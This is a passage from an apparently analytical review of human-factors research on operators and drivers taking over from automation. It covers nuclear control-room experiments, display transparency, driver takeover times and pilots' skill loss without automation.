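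In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped it when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for operators who were out of the loop by searching the results for poor awareness and poor performance, then had experts filter what they found. This left 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the 17 more closely and concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The experimenters had varied displays, staffing and the complexity of the scenarios, but not the degree of automation, so the experiment can't show whether operators with less automation would have done better.

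The other two experiments, both from 2002, come closer to testing the trade-off. They used computerised procedures, which guide operators through the written steps for running a plant and can carry out some of them automatically.

At a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on performance after a failure, on workload or on awareness. The reported statistics fit a sample of only six people, if each worked under all three degrees of automation. The slides describe the participants in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators. Unlike real crews, they worked alone, and they could choose not to use the computerised system. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge these weaknesses.

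The main experiment took place at Halden in Norway, in a simulator that reproduces a complete control room. Eight crews of three professional operators each worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures. The scenario had three phases.

1. For about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not go on to the next step. The remedy was to close a separate block valve.
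2. A disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, brought the relief system back into action. With a valve stuck open, the plant could now cool too fast and lose coolant.
3. The reactor shut down automatically, which triggered the relief system again and gave the crew another chance to deal with the same valve.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, published the results as a test of the lumberjack model. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' response times or performance. The crews' measured awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of what the model predicts. But operators rated the more automated procedures as harder to cooperate with, and said they had more trouble staying in the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers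 of complex human–machine systems".

### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues replied that the Halden experiment could not support so strong a conclusion. Their most important objection was that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. They would have preferred a test in which the system suddenly became unavailable or recommended a wrong step. An aid that keeps working during a plant fault might well help the crew manage it, so a finding of no harm would be unsurprising.

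This objection is partly right. The stuck valve did stop the automation, because the conditions for the next step no longer held. Operators have an automation problem when they expect the machine to run a test and find that it has halted. Many real failures also start in something the automation depends on. But the procedure system halted without misleading anyone. The crews faced a degraded state and then an emergency in the plant, and higher automation did not measurably slow their response to either. The experiment gives no information about wrong advice or silent failures, where theory predicts the widest gap between supervisors and people in active control.

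The measure of awareness is weaker. After each scenario, operators rated how important certain readings were, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator can also work out afterwards which readings mattered. The usual alternative is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions, but this interrupts the work. The ratings were developed from an earlier measure, based on operators' eye movements, that correlated moderately with the freezing method. This supports the ratings only indirectly and is probably not enough to show that automation improved awareness at the moment of failure.

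The sample was also small. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, and still found no significant difference in response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). This answers much of the objection, although power depends on the size of the effect being sought. A range of plausible differences, in seconds, would be more useful to designers than either p-value.

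*The Harder They Fall* also accuses the critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis itself accepted indirect signs of poor awareness, such as failing to notice that the automation was wrong. This complaint is fair and weakens the meta-analysis, but it does not make the Halden ratings any better.

Finally, the Halden experimenters did not measure routine performance, so their results can't show whether automation brought the benefits that are supposed to trade off against its drawbacks.

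The operators' ratings deserve more attention than Jamieson and Skraaning gave them. Wickens and colleagues ask why anyone would collect such opinions and then discount them when they fit the model. The operators may have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar, or they may have sensed a risk that these scenarios did not bring out. Either way, the disagreement between ratings and performance is a problem for human-centred design, because a team that relied on users' opinions would probably have chosen less automation, even though the response times gave no reason to do so.

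Other studies with realistic tasks don't settle whether the trade-off exists. Jamieson and Skraaning list four from outside the nuclear industry. In one, airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation while it worked. In the other three, which involved air traffic controllers and operators of unmanned aircraft, they find little sign of the trade-off. But one of the studies of unmanned aircraft had six participants, and the other had three for each degree of automation. In both, and in the study of 20 air traffic controllers, performance tended to be worse with more automation when conditions were difficult or the aid was unreliable (p = 0.16, 0.07 and 0.14). None of these results is significant alone, but combining them by a standard method gives a p-value of about 0.04. That calculation overstates the evidence, because a critic of the Halden study picked out the results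 after they were known.

Two further control-room experiments found that workload fell with more automation. In Tao (2021), which tested automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant, performance was also good at a high level of automation, but awareness of the situation was poorer. *Impact of Automation*, Balfe's study of rail signalling, found lower workload in both normal and disrupted phases, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. This smaller variation is encouraging because the slowest people determine how many takeovers fail. But the automation kept working during the disruption, so these benefits can't rule out drawbacks when the automation itself fails.

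On balance, more automation seems likely to worsen novices' performance after automation failures in simple tasks, but whether it does so for trained crews remains an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the trade-off isn't a universal law that designers can apply without testing, but they haven't shown that experienced operators are immune to it. Wickens and colleagues accept that whether it applies in real workplaces is unresolved, a weaker position than the 2014 meta-analysis's statement that its results "fairly conclusively" confirmed the effect.

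### Displays that explain the automation

Designers can often change a display more easily than they can change the degree of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that better displays reduced the harm from failures, but it included too few experiments to detect anything except a large difference. Experiments that test transparency directly are more informative.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, distinguish two kinds of automation. Component-level automation acts on individual parts of a plant, such as valves, and operators may not notice. "Agent-oriented" automation carries out a whole job, more as a colleague would. They conclude that transparency may be a powerful remedy for hidden automatic actions at the component level, but warn developers against assuming that it will work for agents.

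The distinction makes sense because a display needs only one symbol next to a valve to show that an interlock has closed it, whereas an agent that is starting up a reactor has a plan, reasons for the plan and alternatives that it has rejected. The operator may not have time to read all of this, but a display that shows only part of it might leave out what the operator needs. The warning matters for the newest autonomous systems because most of them resemble agents more than interlocks.

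Automation must also be transparent to people outside the control room. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) say that operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does, while plant owners and regulators must be able to trace what happened after a failure. These needs may call for different designs, because a detailed log that an investigator can study for a week would be useless to an operator with two minutes to act.

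The broader evidence is more favourable. In a 2022 systematic review of transparency experiments in safety-critical work, van de Merwe and colleagues found a promising trend towards better awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. This suggests that more information need not overload people, at least for the fairly modest additions tested so far.

It is less clear how far these benefits carry over to takeovers. In many transparency experiments, participants decide whether to accept a recommendation about where to send unmanned vehicles. The recommendation may be wrong because the system lacks information about fog, a blocked road or a commander's change of plan. The automation otherwise works as designed, so these experiments mostly concern a degraded state. A display that shows the system's reasoning lets people spot the missing fact. It would help less if the automation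 stopped and left them to steer the vehicles by hand.

The same caution applies to a later maritime experiment. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The sample is good for a study of professionals, but interpreting what a system proposes is only the first part of taking over from it.

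### Displays that show the physics

Ecological displays show the physical constraints of the process. For a tank with water flowing in and out, a conventional display gives the two flows and the water level as separate numbers. An ecological display might draw them so that the operator can see whether the change in level matches the difference between the flows. If 10 litres a second are flowing in and 8 out, the level should rise. If it stays steady, 2 litres a second must be going somewhere else, and the operator can suspect a leak even without a procedure for leaks.

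A display that shows how the parts of the process are related should help most in events that nobody anticipated, because operators then have to reason for themselves and can use the display to do so. For anticipated events, engineers have already done the reasoning and written it into procedures.

In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (2008), Burns and colleagues had licensed operators use traditional displays, more modern "user-centred" displays and ecological displays in a full nuclear simulator. Operators had procedures to support them in only some of the scenarios. The ecological displays improved awareness in the scenarios without procedures, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem. In the scenarios with procedures, the ecological displays brought no consistent improvement, and operators did worse with them on some individual measures.

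This is one of the few results that separate anticipated from unanticipated events, and it fits the prediction quite well. It also raises a difficulty for the claim about human-centred design, because the displays that helped most with unanticipated events came from an analysis of the plant's physics, and they outperformed displays labelled user-centred. A good human-centred team might have analysed the physics too, since it is part of the operators' task, but trials of users working through familiar faults would have given the team little hint that anything was missing.

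Burns and colleagues measured awareness, so their result is evidence that operators noticed more and perhaps understood more. It does not show whether they would act faster or more accurately.

### When the instruments degrade

All displays depend on sensors, which can fail. If the tank in the example has no leak and 10 litres a second are flowing in and out, but a faulty sensor reports an outflow of only 8, the ecological display will show the same pattern as a real leak. An operator who trusts the display may shut down a tank that isn't leaking, while one who knows that the sensor could be wrong may respond to the mismatch by checking the sensor, ideally against an instrument that doesn't share the fault.

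In a 2010 report for the US nuclear regulator, John O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed standards, earlier research and the experience of operating plants, and analysed how faults in one reactor's digital feedwater control could affect its operators. They found that degraded instrumentation was common in plants with digital systems and could have effects as serious as a reactor shutdown. Failing sensors made displays harder to interpret and could make the process itself appear disturbed.

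This evidence shows that the degraded state is a practical problem and that a good interface can become misleading. It didn't come from an experiment, so it can't show how much longer operators take to find a fault on a degraded display, or which design would help them most. A design team can still use it to write test scenarios that include failed sensors.

Experimenters rarely include systemic failures, in which, for example, a bad sensor gives false data to automation that is otherwise working. A review of 164 studies of automated driving found only two that did. In most of the others, the automation entered an unexpected mode or handed control back to the driver. A sudden loss of automation is easy to program and time, but participants then avoid the difficult task of working out which of several plausible readings is false.

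### Few experts and expected failures

Licensed operators are scarce, and their employers need them at work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two conditions, an experiment would need about 34 crews, or more than a hundred operators if each crew has three. The Halden experiment had eight crews. *Novices as models of expert operators* explains how the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has tried to get round the shortage by working with the University of Central Florida, where college students perform common control-room tasks on a generic simulator. The NRC also uses experiments at Halden, records of operators' training and former licence holders. Enough students are available for larger experiments, but using them again raises the question of whether results from novices apply to experts.

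Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, ran an experiment with a simulated nuclear emergency, focusing on workload and trust. Both matter to anyone deciding whether to buy the technology for a plant, but measuring them can't replace a test of failures, since people may feel relaxed and trust a system because they have stopped checking it.

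Participants in almost all of this research have reason to expect trouble. The Halden crews met a stuck relief valve in each of their four scenarios, so by the second they can hardly have been surprised. Crews still varied a good deal in whether and how soon they found the block valve, so the task had not become trivial. In other experiments, people often detect a first failure poorly and later ones better. Averaging over repeated failures will therefore tend to understate how much a rare failure harms performance, for both students and professionals.

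Scripted failures may also overstate how much a failure harms performance, because experimenters often schedule them at random and participants can't learn when the automation is likely to fail. Experienced operators do learn this, and may watch more closely in bad weather or during a start-up. The two biases act in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to correct for it. An experiment could largely avoid both by exposing professionals who had used an aid for months to one realistic failure without warning, but each participant would provide only one useful observation.

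## Simulator and test-track experiments on drivers taking over

Researchers have timed far more takeovers in cars than in control rooms, partly because anyone with a driving licence can take part. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while automation steers and controls the speed. After a few minutes the volunteer starts a second task, such as a game on a tablet. The car then issues a takeover request, and an obstacle appears ahead. The experimenters record when the driver looks up, touches the wheel and first steers or brakes, and how hard the driver does so.

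Takeover time is usually the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, count an input as deliberate when the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal is pressed beyond 10%. Smaller movements may just be the driver steadying the car. Other researchers measure to the moment the driver presses a button or touches the wheel, so times from different experiments aren't strictly comparable.

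Most of these experiments concern conditional automation (Level 3 on the industry's usual scale), which lets drivers look away until the car requests a takeover. The motorway assistance is only partial automation (Level 2), so drivers using it must watch the road throughout.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 average takeover times, one for each condition, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The tasks varied widely. In one study, drivers only had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and used nearly 20 seconds of it.

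A single average is therefore of little use to a designer. Comparisons within the same study are more informative because only one factor changes.

| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time | Five or fewer studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer instead of shorter time budget | +1.35 s | No |
| Second task on a handheld device | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no second task | +1.19 s | Yes |
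| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Visual second task with hands free | +0.29 s | No |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Yes |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | No |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | No |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |

Some of these effects are probably overestimated. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model to all 520 averages, which gave a typical takeover time of 2.15 seconds with an audible request and 2.66 seconds without one. Holding a device added about half a second. The model controls for other differences between studies, but its comparisons differ slightly from those in the table, so neither set of figures is definitive.

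Most of this supports human-centred design, since a team that studied the context of use would soon find that drivers hold their phones. The team might mount the screen on the dashboard, or block handheld tasks when an urgent takeover is possible. Warnings that point towards the hazard had almost no effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparing and training drivers, and giving them enough time, deserved more effort than inventing new kinds of takeover request.

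The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time. If 19 drivers each take over in 2 seconds and one never responds, the reported average is 2 seconds.

### Drivers use the time they have

Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly, which is the least intuitive result in the table. They use the extra time to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking the wheel.

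*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies before reporting a new experiment. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that review, drivers took over in an average of 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds with a budget of 7. The longer budget therefore left drivers 3.96 seconds for the manoeuvre instead of 1.86, which means they used about half of the four extra seconds before taking control. This proportion is approximate because the figures come from different studies.

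In the takeover condition, the time people need is partly linked to the time they have, so designers can't measure takeover time in one situation and subtract it from the time budget in another.

Eriksson and Stanton tested takeovers that were not urgent. Their 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, then took control when prompted. According to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, in the engineering magazine Eureka, the drivers were travelling at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed a car covers about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers reading a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, puts the difference between unhurried and urgent takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds (median), depending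 on the second task.

The 25.7 seconds may include time a driver spent finishing a paragraph, so it doesn't show how long a driver needs in an emergency. But drivers also have to take over at planned motorway exits, which will happen on most journeys. If a car gives everyone 7 seconds before the exit because 7 seconds worked in an emergency experiment, it will hurry the slower drivers unnecessarily. *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, in The Engineer, reports that the researchers warned against using emergency data to set normal lead times. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) likewise urged designers to look at the range of times as well as the average.

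### Why a fast response can be a bad one

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) set the pattern for much of this research with the experiment in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway, and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy with a visual task, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash in the lane. The takeover request came at the same moment, either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have reached the crash. The middle lane was empty, so drivers could steer round the crash or stop. A separate group drove the whole route by hand, without any warning sound.

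| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers who had been using the automation produced two to three times as much acceleration, including braking and swerving, as the manual drivers, although the situation needed only a gentle lane change. With 5 seconds' warning, three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both automated groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lane, so even a fast takeover could have ended in a collision with a car in the blind spot.

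The comparison between automated and manual driving is fairly convincing, even though the manual groups had only eight and five drivers with usable data. The evidence that 7 seconds produced gentler manoeuvres than 5 seconds is much weaker, because the difference in acceleration was not statistically significant (p = 0.42).

The braking times still show how a slower average can be safer. If the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the earlier motorway example, a driver given a 5-second warning must start braking within 2.62 seconds to stop before the crash. If braking times follow a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Gold and colleagues measured (2.06 and 0.34 seconds), about 5% of drivers will brake too late. With a 7-second warning, the limit is 4.62 seconds. The mean rises to 3.10 seconds and the standard deviation to 0.66, but only about 1% of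 drivers will brake too late. Both percentages are probably too low, because takeover times usually have a longer slow tail than a normal distribution, but drivers who brake too late may still avoid the crash by steering.

Acceleration is an imperfect measure of takeover quality, because an emergency stop is sometimes the right response. The smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre is imperfect too. A longer time is read as safer, but Liang and colleagues point out that a driver can achieve one by braking abruptly. That driver scores badly on acceleration and may be hit from behind. A study needs both measures, and preferably a record of where the driver looked.

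Takeover time also stops too early, before drivers have the car under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured both stages in 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, then a further 3.89 seconds on average, and up to 21.2 seconds, to regain control. Measuring only the time to the button would have missed more than half of the average total.

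### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Cars with partial automation commonly check that drivers are paying attention by sensing hands on the wheel or tracking their eyes. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how effective such checks are. They ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers, using highly reliable automation that drivers had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a bag of rubbish. The automation did not deal with the obstacle.

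Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into the car or the bag of rubbish while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the automation's limits. With this number of drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 39%, so the problem is real under these conditions but its size is uncertain. The figure also includes drivers who hit the bag, who may have made a sensible decision.

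These drivers had noticed the object but had apparently not realised that they needed to act. After half an hour in which the automation handled everything, it was natural for them to expect it to handle the object too. A camera can check where a driver is looking but can't detect this expectation. In terms of the takeover condition, an attention warning shortens the time to notice but may not shorten the time to understand.

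Attention warnings are still useful. A driver looking at a phone won't see the obstacle, and in related test-track experiments drivers responded more safely when the automation asked them to take over before the same event. But the result is evidence against using attention as the measure of success. A team could test its reminders with users, confirm that they bring drivers' eyes back to the road, and still release a car in which a quarter of supervising drivers hit obstacles.

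Victor and colleagues concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. This advice is similar to Young and Stanton's cliff-edge principle, although Victor and colleagues' second option still allows partial automation.

### Earlier and staged warnings

The simplest remedy is to warn drivers sooner. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with a lead time of 3 seconds, but reacted most safely and experienced the least demand with 7 seconds. It also cites two other experiments. One found the best overall reactions at 6 seconds, and the other found the best awareness of the situation between 16 and 30 seconds. These results don't necessarily conflict, since steering round a parked car requires less understanding of the situation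 than joining a busy road.

Liang and colleagues found recommended time budgets for taking over that ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where they could make the comparison, the recommended budgets exceeded average takeover times by 6 seconds, and takeovers averaged 2.65 seconds. That gives a budget of 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels nearly 290 metres. At that speed, a car can't give that much warning of an obstacle that its sensors detect at 200 metres.

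They therefore recommend adapting the budget to the driver. The car would predict how long this driver will take, then add a buffer for prediction errors and for the manoeuvre itself. It might base the prediction on the driver's gaze, hand position and the traffic. Too long a budget can also cause problems, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then worsen, but they present it as a qualitative pattern and have not measured where the peak is.

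The idea looks useful for planned takeovers, where the car can control the timing of its request. In an emergency, the car can give the driver more time only if it detects the problem earlier or slows down. Cars on the road can also give drivers much less time than laboratory experiments do. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two real cars issued their requests only about half a second before leaving the lane.

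The car can also warn in stages, first asking the driver to watch the road and then requesting a takeover only if one proves necessary. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance?* compares takeovers with and without such a monitoring request. Takeover times ranged from 0.4 to 3.4 seconds with it and from 1.3 to 4.0 seconds without. More importantly, between 18% and 26% of participants took control before looking at the road when there was no monitoring request, compared with fewer than 2.6% when there was one. Until these drivers looked at the road, neither they nor the car was watching it.

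That is a large improvement in quality, but part of it comes from the earlier warning, because takeover time is measured only from the second signal. A single request issued as early as the monitoring request might have worked as well. Staged warnings also add interruptions. If most monitoring requests are not followed by a takeover request, drivers may learn to glance up and return to their phones, and a short simulator session gives them little time to learn this.

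### Displays of uncertainty

A car could instead continuously display its automation's level of uncertainty, so that drivers can prepare before any takeover request. In 2013, teams led by Tove Helldin and Johannes Beller tested such displays in driving simulators. In Helldin's study, drivers who saw the display took over sooner, although they also spent more time looking away from the road. In Beller's study, drivers with the display kept a larger margin from the vehicle ahead when the automation failed than drivers without it.

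The trade-off in Helldin's experiment is acceptable if the display is accurate, because a driver can then sensibly relax when it shows high confidence and pay attention when it shows low confidence. But the display can only show uncertainty that the software has calculated. If the camera misses a motorcyclist completely, the display may show full confidence while the car steers towards the motorcycle, and a driver who has learned to trust the display will be worse off than one who never had it.

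### Silent failures and shared steering

In a silent failure, the driver gets no takeover request. The meta-analysis found that a request saves 0.58 seconds, but this is a poor guide to the effect of losing it, because those studies measured time from a critical event and the figures again left out drivers who never reacted. If an automated steering system drifts gently, there may be no such event for the driver to react to.

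In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers had to spot pedestrians and other visible hazards unaided. Those using partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than those driving by hand, and had less time left before a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted before the hazard became critical. This supports the prediction that people supervising automation do worse than people in active control, though the experiment tested responses to road hazards, not to automation faults.

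*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study, examines a fault near a bend. It concludes that people are generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to detect a dangerous malfunction by comparing what the car does with what it should do. It recommends a warning at least 1.74 seconds before the bend, the upper limit of drivers' steering reaction times, but notes that drivers often ignore such warnings.

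A car that can't warn the driver of its failures might still keep the driver involved in steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver feels how the automation is steering. In traded control, the automation steers alone until the driver pushes against it, then gives the driver full control.

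The drivers overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h. In each automated trial, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. George and colleagues reported the differences in standard deviations:

- drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner with shared control (p < 0.001)
- the smallest time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer with shared control (p = 0.03)
- the greatest force that drivers applied to the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations lower with shared control (p < 0.001)
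- conflict between the driver's force and the automation's did not differ detectably.

The experimenters used a different sign of the driver's response to measure reaction time in each mode, so the difference in reaction time is weaker evidence than it looks. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because they calculated it the same way for both modes. The benefit on that measure is small, and it would not be significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons they made. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. They had warned the drivers that the automation might fail, and it failed in all eight automated trials, so drivers had reason to expect the failures even though they were silent.

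Shared control also had drawbacks. Some drivers disliked a wheel that resisted them, and drivers felt that the car understood them less well when there was more conflict over the steering. Subtle guidance in the direction the driver wanted to go made the control feel more meaningful. The automation can easily provide this when it is right, but during a silent failure its guidance pushes the driver towards the motorcyclist.

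Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to say that they had sufficient control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The nuclear operators' ratings at Halden also did not match their performance.

### Giving control back to the car

Researchers have studied the return from manual to automatic control much less than takeovers. Zhang and colleagues included only takeovers by the driver, so the 129 studies can't show how well people hand control back. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took control and handed it back, but nearly all the warnings and remedies above concern takeovers.

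Under the traded control in George and colleagues' experiment, a torque of more than 0.2 newton metres on the wheel, which is a light touch, switches off the automation's steering. Once the driver's torque has stayed below that level for a second, the automation gradually takes over again. A driver who has just avoided a motorcyclist may relax, feel the wheel begin to move and have to work out whether the automation is steering. The automation is still following the path that caused the problem. This is likely to cause the mode confusion that Woods and Sarter described in cockpits.

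A button would make the return of control deliberate, but the driver would have another action to remember. Gold and colleagues' simulator had one, although steering or braking also switched the automation off. A proper test of the return would measure how often drivers believe that the car is steering when it isn't, and the reverse, which takeover time and acceleration don't show.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulators have driven worse, responded later and made more aggressive avoidance manoeuvres after a period of automation, and that longer periods seem to make this worse. The team took 17 drivers to a test track because nobody knew how far these findings applied to real driving. If the aftereffects also occur there, a driver who has taken over successfully may still drive worse for some time.

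### What simulators cannot show

Drivers in a simulator may respond slowly because they feel safe, or finish the game on the tablet because the experimenter seems to want them to. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time, which is mildly reassuring, but only five of their 129 studies used a real car. They suggest that simulators may show the direction of an effect correctly even when the number of seconds is wrong. If so, drivers on the road probably do respond faster to a sound than to a silent icon, but 2.72 seconds is not a safe figure to build into a car.

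Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure from the experiments. Many of the people testing manufacturers' prototypes are presumably trained and watching for problems, whereas participants in simulators are often playing a game when they are asked to take over, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary drivers are quicker on real roads.

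A test track adds a real car and real motion, but drivers still know the event is staged. For more realism, researchers can use public roads, with a hidden human driver imitating the automation. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tried takeover requests this way in real traffic jams, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Their eight participants were professional driving assessors, who are probably much more attentive than ordinary commuters. Records of ordinary driving and crashes avoid the artificial setting, but investigators can't control what happens.

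Experiments can reproduce danger more easily than habit. Gold and colleagues' drivers had used the automation for a quarter of an hour when it handed over, and Victor and colleagues' for half an hour. An owner may use it for months without incident. If half an hour of reliable automation is enough for some people to watch themselves hit an obstacle, months of it may be worse, although owners may also learn when to expect trouble, as experienced plant operators do.

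Takeover requests in experiments are also far too frequent. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received one every 30 to 45 seconds. In 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people took part in several conditions, and one previous takeover made drivers about a second faster. An owner whose last request came six months ago may well be slower than any of them. Even 4,556 participants are too few to reveal a lapse that affects one takeover in 100,000, but such a lapse would matter in a fleet that makes millions of journeys.

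## Skill tests: how people perform when the automation is unavailable

Airline pilots and hospital doctors may work with automation for years, long enough to lose skills that a driver would not forget during half an hour in a simulator. Researchers can switch the automation off and measure how much skill remains. These tests concern the reversionary state, where good manual controls are of little use to someone who has forgotten how to do the job. A design team therefore has to do much of its work for this state in advance, by helping people maintain their skills while the automation is running.

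### Pilots without their navigation computer

Pilots lose some skills much faster than others. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) had lasted surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, working out where the aircraft was and recognising faults, had deteriorated significantly.

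Airline pilots today fly often, but computers do much of the work. Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at NASA. The pilots had flown an average of nearly 18,000 hours, including 623 in the past year. The copilot, who was working with the researchers, did what the pilot asked but never pointed out a mistake.

For the hand-eye test, the pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, then by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying by hand with only the basic instruments at work. The experimenters counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude. While arriving at the airport, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with the autopilot, 11 with the steering display and 7 with the basic instruments.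 These differences were not statistically significant, and recent practice did not predict who made errors. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table appear inconsistent about which condition produced which result.

The experimenters then took away the flight management computer, and the pilots had to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned to do this, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen could still tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. They had trouble keeping track of what came next:

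- four pilots failed to begin a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart
- seven misplaced the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more
- three went below the minimum altitude
- six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach.

Only one pilot completed the exercise without any errors of this kind. Casner told the news service Inside Science that building a mental picture of the flight and keeping it up to date is "flat-out intellectual work".

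The pilots also faced three instrument faults with the automatic warnings secretly disabled, which tested silent failures in a degraded state. Nearly all of them noticed that something was wrong, but this didn't help them much. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although there was a working altimeter across the cockpit. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more. Understanding the fault was the weak step in the takeover condition, and this kind of confusion can lead to a loss of control when an autopilot disconnects.

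About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the navigation computer and 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the link could be strong or almost negligible. Both measurements also come from the same day, so they can't show that years of inattention had weakened the skill.

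The experiment is good evidence that experienced pilots can be poor at keeping track of a flight without the computer. It is reasonable to infer from their training that they were once better at it, but nobody measured this. The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon every week.

### Hand control that becomes less precise

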